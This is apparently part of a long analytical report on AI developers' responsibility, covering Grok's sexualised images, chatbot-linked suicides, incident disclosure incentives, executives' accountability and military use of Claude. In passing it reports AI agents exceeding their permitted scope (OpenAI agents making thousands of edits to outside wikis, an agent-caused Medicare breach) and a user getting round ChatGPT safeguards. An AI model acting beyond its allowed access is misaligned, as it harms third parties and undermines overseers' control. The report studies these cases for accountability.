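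xAI could easily have foreseen this. Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread on X in January 2024, so widely that the site temporarily blocked searches for her name. In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge found that a "spicy" setting in Grok's video tool produced topless clips of Swift without being asked for nudity. xAI's own usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people.

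Musk first responded that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Users who did this deserve much of the blame, but xAI shares it because it owned X, ran the model, and supplied the tool that altered strangers' photographs.

Some news outlets reported that Grok had apologised. A user had prompted the chatbot to write the apology, so it was not evidence of what xAI thought or intended to do.

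On 9 January, xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop everyone from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that it still often produced sexualised pictures, even when they told it the people pictured had not consented.

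The problem came to light almost immediately because the images were public and the people in them complained, but xAI then delayed acting on it. At the average rate in the campaign group's estimate, each day of delay allowed about 270,000 more sexualised images. Within hours, xAI could have switched off the editing of photographs of people, then restored it once the safeguards worked. The burden of that precaution was small, so this is the clearest of the three cases under Hand's formula. xAI also knew about the risk from early January, and it is hard to think of a purpose that would justify it, so the charge of recklessness is strong for the days before it acted.

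Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own later that month. Opening an investigation does not mean a regulator has found a violation, but the case against xAI rests mainly on the public images and the company's own announcements, which anyone could check without waiting for a ruling.

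### Deaths linked to chatbots

The third case involves much graver harm, but its cause is much less certain. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. The plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later died by suicide.

Megan Garcia brought one of the first such suits in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son. She sued Google and Character.AI, a company that makes companion chatbots. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. News reports often mix several kinds of statement about these cases:

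| Statement | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations | His parents' allegation |
| ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times | OpenAI's reply in court |
| ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations | OpenAI's public admission in August 2025 |
| Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim | A judge's preliminary ruling in May 2025 |
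| Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia | A settlement in January 2026, with no finding of fault |

The Raines' allegation and OpenAI's reply could both be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still continue a conversation it should have stopped. OpenAI also says that the boy got around its safeguards and had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT. A court would need the full transcripts, and probably medical evidence, to decide how much the conversations contributed to his death. The settlement with Garcia does not establish fault, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial it might have won.

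A death that follows conversations with a chatbot does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it. Worldwide, about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and at that rate roughly 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some chatbots may also have persuaded people to get help, and those cases rarely reach a court.

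But these numbers do not excuse a company that ignored a known danger. In the same month, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million people a week. A company with that many vulnerable users needs safeguards that work in long conversations. Every developer had also had a public warning from Garcia's suit six months before Adam Raine died.

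A month after the Raines sued, OpenAI added parental controls, including alerts to parents when its systems detect signs of acute distress. The change shows that these precautions were feasible. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have adopted them earlier, because companies often improve their products after an accident they could not have prevented. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them.

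| Question | Medicare breach | Grok's images | Adam Raine's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it foreseeable? | Yes, in general terms | Yes, from similar images on X | Yes, in general terms |
| What safeguards existed? | Weak containment and incomplete monitoring | A written ban, poorly enforced | Referrals to help; the parents say these were inadequate |
| How soon did the company know? | Within 54 days | Almost at once | Disputed; its systems allegedly flagged messages |
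| Who was told, and when? | The government, after 83 days | The images were already public | The parents found the conversations after his death |
| What changed? | Training pauses, no live internet, wider monitoring | A paywall, then a block with gaps | Parental controls and alerts |

### Why openness can look like carelessness

Everyone could see Grok's images, but outsiders might never have heard about most of OpenAI's 19 incidents if the company had not published them. This creates a problem for anyone who compares developers by counting their failures. The number that the public sees is

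published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a careful developer has 20 incidents, detects 90 per cent of them and publishes all it detects. A careless developer has 100, detects 20 per cent and publishes a tenth of the ones it detects. The public will see 18 incidents from the careful developer and two from the careless one. Anyone who judges them by the number of published incidents will think the careful developer is nine times as bad, although the careless one had five times as many incidents.

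*Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The count reflects which companies write up their incidents in enough detail for others to use. Treating it as a measure of misconduct would make Anthropic look seven times as bad as OpenAI, and xAI would appear to have no misconduct at all.

OpenAI does not deserve full credit for openness, however. Its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about coding, and the company knew about this for weeks but said nothing until outside researchers published the evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes its explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". A similar case may add little to what safety researchers know, but it matters a great deal to the person whose website the agents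 are using. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that outsiders had since traced more activity, including edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built.

Observers can estimate how many incidents a company leaves out by checking how many of those found independently by outsiders it had already published. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. If outsiders find ten incidents and the developer had already published four of them, it has probably published about 40 per cent of the total. If its own list has 20 entries, the true number is then around 50. The estimate is rough, because outsiders mostly find incidents that leave traces on public websites. A company that publishes only what it expects others to discover would look more open than it is.

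### Voluntary reports, legal duties and credit

On 16 September, OpenAI adopted a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide not to publish it. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve third parties generally follow a slower schedule.

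The Medicare breach would probably have gone on that slower track. It makes sense to delay a public report of a break-in so the victim can fix the weakness before criminals hear about it, but that is no reason to delay telling the victim. A better rule would set a short deadline for notifying the victim privately and a longer one for publication.

Existing laws do little to fill the gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but mostly limits that term to deaths, injuries and signs of increased catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". A system that collected reports only about products on the market would also miss many of OpenAI's incidents, which happened during training and testing.

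In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a broader arrangement in which developers would report harm and near misses to governments, independent experts and each other. Only governments would see commercially sensitive details about how developers build and use their models. A developer would receive its rivals' safety reports only if it contributed its own. This would give companies a reason to take part other than public praise, but the public would still need summaries to judge any particular developer.

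Whether a company reports an incident depends partly on what it expects to lose. Suppose that reporting would cost it $50 million in lost business, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of outsiders exposing the incident if it stays silent. If they do, it loses the same $50 million and pays a penalty for hiding the incident. A company that cares only about money will report when

50 < 0.2 × (50 + penalty)

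The penalty must therefore exceed $200 million. Lawmakers and observers can bring that figure down in two ways:

| Change | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | More than $200 million |
| Credit for honesty cuts the cost of reporting to $20 million | More than $50 million |
| Inspections raise the chance of exposure to 50 per cent | More than $50 million |

Credit for self-reporting and inspections work well together, and either makes a moderate penalty more effective. Aviation has relied on such credit since the 1970s. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. AI developers could receive similar protection for reporting near misses. It should not remove responsibility for serious harm or reward a company that reports a problem only after a journalist asks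 about it.

Observers can give companies credit for finding and reporting incidents without waiting for a law. They should judge a company less harshly for an incident it found and promptly reported than for the same incident found by someone else. If a developer that runs similar agents reports no incidents, they should treat its record as unknown rather than clean. Observers can still blame a company for what it discloses. OpenAI's openness about the Medicare breach, for example, doesn't make its containment in June any better.

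Australia is likely to go further. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the country will require companies to report such breaches. The official recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

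The effect of a deadline would depend on when it starts. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent the email. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and it would give companies a reason not to look for incidents. The Australian review also raises the possibility of a "failure to prevent" offence, which could address this weakness. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is liable for its associates' bribes unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them. A similar rule for AI agents would make poor monitoring a legal risk for the developer, even if it never discovered the incident itself.

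## Judging executives rather than companies

If failing to prevent incidents were an offence, a company could be punished even if none of its executives knew about the danger. To call the chief executive irresponsible too, a critic has to show that the executive had authority over the decision, knew about the danger or avoided learning of it, and had a real alternative.

### What a charge against a leader needs

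American courts have long asked similar questions about the heads of food companies. In the early 1970s, federal inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse owned by Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Acme's president, John Park, said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court restored his conviction in 1975. Park had the authority to fix the problem, and an earlier letter about similar conditions at another warehouse had given him reason to doubt that his subordinates would. He would have had a defence if he had been powerless to prevent the violation.

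An executive's authority is easy to establish at xAI, where Elon Musk sets the pace of construction and so shares the blame for the turbines. It is harder to establish at Google DeepMind, because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to the chief executive of Google.

Ignorance is a poor excuse if the leader arranged it. The Supreme Court treats people as wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An executive who never thought to ask doesn't meet that definition but may still be negligent.

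A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard these cases can be to judge. In May 2024, reporters revealed that the company could cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have", which is close to an admission of negligence. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried Altman's signature. The signature shows that he had the chance to find out about the terms, but it doesn't prove that he knew, because busy executives sign papers they haven't read closely.

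How much choice a leader had depends partly on who controls the company. An executive whose board insists on a release may only be able to object or resign. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can rarely claim that anyone forced a decision on him.

### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Almost all staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The episode still dominates discussion of his character.

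A chief executive's candour matters to safety because directors can only prevent what they know about. If the chief executive misreports a model's tests, the board may approve a release it would otherwise have stopped. Lying to a colleague about a promotion is also wrong, but it doesn't undermine the board's oversight of safety.

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the directors dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that they had been free to remove him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means only that his conduct was not so bad that the board had no choice, though people often cite it as clearing him. OpenAI kept the full report private, so outsiders cannot see what conduct the lawyers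 were describing.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said later in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account is compatible with the review, because a board might dismiss a chief executive when it cannot rely on what he tells it, without believing that any particular product is unsafe. If Toner is right, though, the directors were using inaccurate information to supervise OpenAI's safety work.

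Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and his top deputy of turning it towards profit without his knowledge, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

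The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*), but that finding was about the deadline for filing the suit. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that Altman was honest, nor did the jury find him dishonest and let him off on a technicality.

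The testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is more informative about Altman than the verdict, which left allegations of manipulation and a toxic work culture largely unresolved, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that five witnesses described Altman as dishonest, and that he acknowledged under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie". His admission proves little, because most truthful people would have to say the same under oath. The five witnesses' testimony is stronger evidence, since they faced cross-examination too. Still, a lawyer who can choose among hundreds of former colleagues could probably find five critics of almost any executive, and Musk owns a competing company.

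There are good grounds for doubting Altman's candour, but much less evidence that he knowingly exposed the public to a dangerous model. To connect the two, a critic should name a false statement about safety that he made to the people supervising him, and show that he knew it was false and that they would have acted differently had they known the truth. Toner's allegation comes closest to meeting this standard.

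### What leaders say and what their companies lobby for

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for outside governance of AI, as Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports. Their companies' records on legislation are a useful check on such appeals. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a gap between speech and conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and the evidence they worked from includes the following:

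| Leader | What the leader said | What happened on legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change | Google DeepMind opposed California's SB 1047; industry groups representing Google opposed later safety bills in California and Illinois |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In 2023, he urged the US Senate to require licences and outside audits | OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026 |
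| Elon Musk, xAI | In 2026, he told a jury that AI "could kill us all" | Musk personally supported SB 1047; xAI is silent on most policy questions |

The reviewers made this criticism most sharply of Google DeepMind. It is a fair criticism of Google, but Hassabis does not run Google's lobbying. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out on AI, and the company's lobbying fits that view well. Hassabis can instead be criticized for not publicly opposing lobbying that conflicts with his own warnings, though he may have objected in private.

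Altman is more open to criticism because he leads the company that did the lobbying. By 2025 he was telling Congress that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous". He was entitled to change his mind in two years, but OpenAI was already lobbying against parts of the EU's law in the year he asked senators for licences. He could reply that he wanted licences for far more powerful systems, while the European dispute was about models like GPT-4. That distinction is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if he had backed a binding approval rule once the more powerful systems existed.

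Critics also cite Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $125 million and opposes liability rules and mandatory testing before release. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start it, but OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company does not directly fund such groups. The fund is therefore evidence mainly about Brockman, and about Altman only if he encouraged it.

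The reviewers wrote that OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, but the Future of Life Institute's evidence lists no public position on that bill. It does describe a letter in which OpenAI urged the state's governor to follow federal and international standards instead of adding separate requirements. Someone could fairly call that resistance to state regulation, but the claim that OpenAI "opposed SB 53" rests on an interpretation.

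Anthropic was not among the three companies in the reviewers' finding, and it had given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Its reputation for seeking regulation suffered in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called this bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under the circulated bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

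That test is demanding, because a government that had to prove a disaster was imminent might have to wait until it was too late. Amodei has himself argued that the industry must slow down before a disaster is at hand. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Amodei had opposed federal attempts to do so in 2025. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

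Anthropic circulated the bill's text in confidence, so the public heard Amodei's appeals for strong rules without seeing the terms his company was proposing to lawmakers. There is a reasonable case for a modest bill, since a weak law that Congress passes may protect people better than a strong one it rejects, and a company that drafts a compromise does more than one that says nothing. But Anthropic could have made that argument openly. It is unknown whether Amodei approved each clause, but he should be able to explain them because he has made legislation a personal cause.

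Lobbying supports a charge of irresponsibility most strongly when a leader's own warnings show that they knew of a danger and the company tries to remove a safeguard against it, which is a more serious fault than hypocrisy alone.

### Amodei and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei said in June he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" but said that the use of Claude did not breach Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

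The US military had certainly been using Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it to make intelligence assessments, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. It is much less clear whether Claude contributed to this particular strike, and the Future of Life Institute writes only of a "reported link".

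Amodei had some claim to have been careful. Days earlier, he had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude because he would not permit fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Anthropic lost the contract. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (Ma, 2026) recounts that President Trump accused the company of endangering troops, but Amodei did not change his position. *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* (Channel 4 News) reports that the White House also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that the company sued the Pentagon. Keeping a limit despite losing a contract and the president's goodwill is better evidence of sincerity than any essay.

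Trump's opinion then changed. In June, after Anthropic quickly obeyed an order restricting foreigners' access to its newest models, he said it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Both times, he seems to have been judging how well the company cooperated with his government rather than how much care it took over the people its models might harm.

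The limits Amodei defended did not rule out using Claude to help find targets, so his defence depends on how effective a safeguard the final human decision is. Stan reports that the Pentagon used a system that runs Claude to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. If ten teams of officers had split the targets and checked them around the clock, each team would have had about 14 minutes per target. If officers had checked most of the list in the weeks before, they might have had hours for each. Amodei had no means of telling whether the human decision was a serious safeguard or a formality.

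Amodei said that Anthropic lacked access to the details. *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) describes this as part of a wider gap in knowledge among executives who sell AI to the military. The public evidence doesn't show that Amodei took steps to avoid learning the truth, so it doesn't support a charge of wilful blindness, and secrecy is normal in military work. He also argued, correctly, that military commanders make terrible mistakes even at the best of times, but a supplier who expects such mistakes has more reason to ask for reports of them.

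He had two alternatives that did not require seeing classified records of the strike. Anthropic could have required the military, as a condition of sale, to tell a few Anthropic employees with security clearance whenever Claude contributed to a mistaken attack. The Pentagon might have refused, and Anthropic may have asked for something similar in private. The company could also have used simulations to test how Claude chooses targets.

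An outside firm, Vals AI, later ran such a test. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 classed a primary school in Iran as a military target in 69 to 72 per cent of the simulations. A developer can therefore learn something about this danger without the Pentagon's permission. The test does not show what happened in February, when the military was using an earlier model, and the result could depend heavily on what Claude was told about the building.

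It is fair to say that Amodei sold a product for use in war on terms that left him unable to find out whether it had helped to kill children in Minab. Calling him reckless over those deaths would go well beyond the evidence. But he has known since June at the latest that the terms left him unable to check, so he would have less excuse for accepting them again.

### Staff who leave and staff who stay

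Outsiders often can't prove what executives know, so critics look to employees for evidence. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

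*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon said the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure on it, though he did not call the work fake. Researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

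Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was one of the employees who agreed. Alignment means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

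These two kinds of statement deserve different weight. Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and he had no obvious motive to admit that it lacked one while the company was preparing to sell shares. His 10 per cent figure is a personal estimate, and equally expert people disagree about it. Coxon trained models, so he could see how fast the work moved and hear what colleagues said in private, but he may not have known what Amodei told the board or what Anthropic was negotiating with governments.

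*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, so it is hard to believe that his warnings were marketing, as sceptics often claim of such warnings. He could still be wrong, because people also make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

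Before he left, several researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week in February of the same year, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). In November, Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold models back, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases. Such reporting is useful because it includes the views of employees who have not resigned, but "many" could mean thirty people or a thousand.

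Counting public critics is a poor way to measure opinion inside a company. In an invented example, two developers each employ 2,000 people:

| | Staff who think the company is reckless | Share of them who say so publicly | Public critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 100 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| Second developer | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 5 |

Outsiders see five critics at each company, although alarm is ten times as common at the second. People may keep quiet because they hold shares, fear for their careers or have signed an agreement. The number of critics also depends on who joins. Someone who thinks building frontier AI is indefensible will probably never apply to a company that does it, while a company that advertises its concern for safety will recruit people who worry about safety and are more willing to say so. This may be part of the reason Anthropic has such prominent internal critics.

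### How companies treat their critics

Silence from former employees is least reassuring when they face serious consequences for speaking. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars its former director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir, *Careless People*, or disparaging the company. By June 2026, her lawyer was saying that he could not promote the book either.

Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and private information about staff. A ban on disparagement goes further, because it can cover criticism that is true and reveals no secret. At $50,000 a breach, ten critical interviews could cost Wynn-Williams half a million dollars. Her case is not about the safety of Meta's models, but other employees will notice the penalty, which makes the silence of the people who test those models harder to interpret.

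The Future of Life Institute scored the companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. One item was whether a company explicitly promises that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block reports about safety. Anthropic and Google scored 9 on it, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0. None of the nine companies in the index got any credit for checking for retaliation against the whistleblower in the year after an investigation.

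Actual cases are harder to interpret than policies. OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but she could have objected to the product and also committed misconduct, or she could be innocent and have lost her job for reasons unrelated to her objection. Without evidence from the company's investigation, an observer should not treat the case as proof of retaliation or of its absence.

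A leader who wanted outsiders to see a lack of public complaints from staff as a good sign could commission an anonymous survey and publish the results. The institute suggests that at least 70 per cent of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The public would learn more from that percentage than from the number of resignations.

### Character or incentives?

Some people think the focus on individuals is misplaced. Stanciuc describes Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply as evidence of a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe in the danger, but nobody believes that one company stopping by itself would help. On this view, replacing Altman or Amodei would change little, because competition, investors and governments would push any successor in the same direction.

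Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg differ greatly in temperament and in what they say about risk, yet all four of their companies weakened their pause pledges and, between 2024 and 2026, dropped earlier bans on military use. The executives' circumstances therefore probably explain these decisions better than their characters do.

But companies in the same circumstances can make different choices. Anthropic and xAI both need government goodwill and enormous amounts of money, yet Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract to keep two limits on military use, while xAI promised AI "without ideological constraints" to the military. Competitive pressure alone evidently did not determine their choices.

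Leaders also shape the incentives they later complain about. OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit board the power to dismiss the chief executive, but that formal power proved weaker than it looked. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that his removal put at risk, and their threat to leave helped reverse the decision. They may well have had other reasons to support him, but the company had given them a large financial interest in the outcome by paying them in equity.

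Musk sued OpenAI over its drift from its nonprofit purpose, while his company xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, which legally required it to consider the public as well as its shareholders. No competitor forced Musk to drop that status, and xAI was still describing itself to the court as a benefit corporation in May 2025.

The same goes for many of the weaknesses that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found. xAI has not said who makes the final decision on safety, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. Competition can explain why a company refuses to pause for a year while its rivals continue, but it explains much less well why a company fails to name the person who can stop a launch, since naming that person takes almost no effort and gives rivals no advantage.

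A change of leader can provide a rough test of how much a company's conduct depends on the person in charge. In 2025 Meta put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work, and the reviewers have since noticed more attention to catastrophic risks. Wang may have influenced this, but legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were also approaching and Zuckerberg remained in control, so the improvement can't confidently be credited to Wang's character.

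Incentives excuse some decisions much better than others. Competitive pressure gives a leader a reasonable defence for declining to stop alone, but a weak one for lobbying against a rule that would have stopped competitors too.

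## How public judgements go wrong

People who judge AI companies have their own incentives and blind spots. A common mistake is to treat the result of a decision as proof of whether the decision was good.

### Judging decisions by their results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, measured the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome in five experiments with undergraduates. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the doctor had the same information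 in both versions.

| Experiment | Students | What they judged | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.7 points higher after a success |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5 points higher, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the doctor's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 and 3.4 points higher |
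| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student gamble on their behalf | More willing after wins, less willing after losses |

Someone who reads that a patient died may reasonably suspect that the doctor missed a warning sign. A similar suspicion can't explain how students judged gambles, because nobody can foresee the spin of a fair roulette wheel. The students even thought less of people for refusing a gamble that would have paid off.

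In one version of the fifth experiment, the losing player made the better choice. The player drew a card from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, where red won $20, and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching was sensible for the loser, who had drawn black, but the winner's red card was some reason to think the first deck was rich in red, so the winner should have stayed with it. Yet 12 of the 29 students who read about the loser became less willing to let that player decide for them, compared with one of the 29 who read about the winner.

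Knowing about the bias does not remove it. Baron and Hershey asked eight students from the first experiment whether results should affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports the same bias in a repeat of the first experiment with 692 people online.

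Results can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result should raise suspicion when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. Outsiders are usually in this position with AI companies, so they are right to become more suspicious after an accident, but it is a mistake to become equally reassured when there hasn't been one.

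In a hypothetical example, a careless developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a careful one has a 0.2 per cent chance. An observer thinks a company is equally likely to be either. If it causes a disaster in its first year, the chance that it is careless rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If it goes five years without one, the chance falls only to 48 per cent, because about nine in ten careless developers would also have avoided a disaster for that long.

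A reckless company that has been lucky so far looks much like a careful one. Its executives may be fooled too. Baron and Hershey suspect that people who judge their own decisions by results grow smug when they succeed, and a smug executive may cut precautions that never seemed necessary. An outside assessor can avoid being misled by results by grading a release decision the week the model comes out, before anyone knows how it turned out.

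### Moral luck

Outcome bias is a bias only if results should not affect the verdict. In two 1976 papers, both titled *Moral Luck*, the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel asked whether results should affect blame.

Nagel considers a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. Most people will blame the driver far more if the car kills a pedestrian than if nobody is there. Yet we also tend to think that people deserve blame only for what they control, and the driver did not control where the pedestrian was walking. Nagel saw no easy way to resolve this conflict. People don't control their upbringing or the situations they face either, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would blame almost nobody.

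Bernard Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to make great art in Tahiti. Williams thinks only success could justify the choice, and the painter can't know whether he will succeed. Even if he paints a masterpiece, his family might still have a legitimate complaint. The leaders of AI companies are making a similar bet. If AI cures most major diseases, many people will say these leaders were right to build it, but someone who never agreed to the risk could still object to being exposed to it.

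The two drivers were equally reckless, even if one has much more to answer for. Courts already separate recklessness from liability for harm, since a drunk driver who hits nobody can be convicted but has no victim to compensate. Likewise, two AI developers who skip the same test for the same reason are equally irresponsible, even if only one of their models hurts someone and only that developer has a victim to compensate. Someone who thinks a death adds to the blame can still accept that good luck doesn't make anyone less reckless.

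Nagel also describes luck in circumstances. A man who left Germany on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. A developer whose models trail the frontier has a much milder form of this luck. It may have kept its pledge to pause only because it has never built a model dangerous enough to test the pledge.

### Why raters disagree

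Observers who ignore results can still reach different verdicts on the same company. Investors have long had this problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and found correlations between pairs of agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. In an earlier version of the paper, the average was 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

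To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into shared categories and estimated how each agency combined them into a rating. They then divided the disagreement among three causes, each of which also affects ratings of AI companies:

| Cause | Share of the disagreement | Example from ESG ratings | Example from AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: raters measure the same thing differently | 56% | Judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases | Judging openness by technical disclosures or by positions on regulation |
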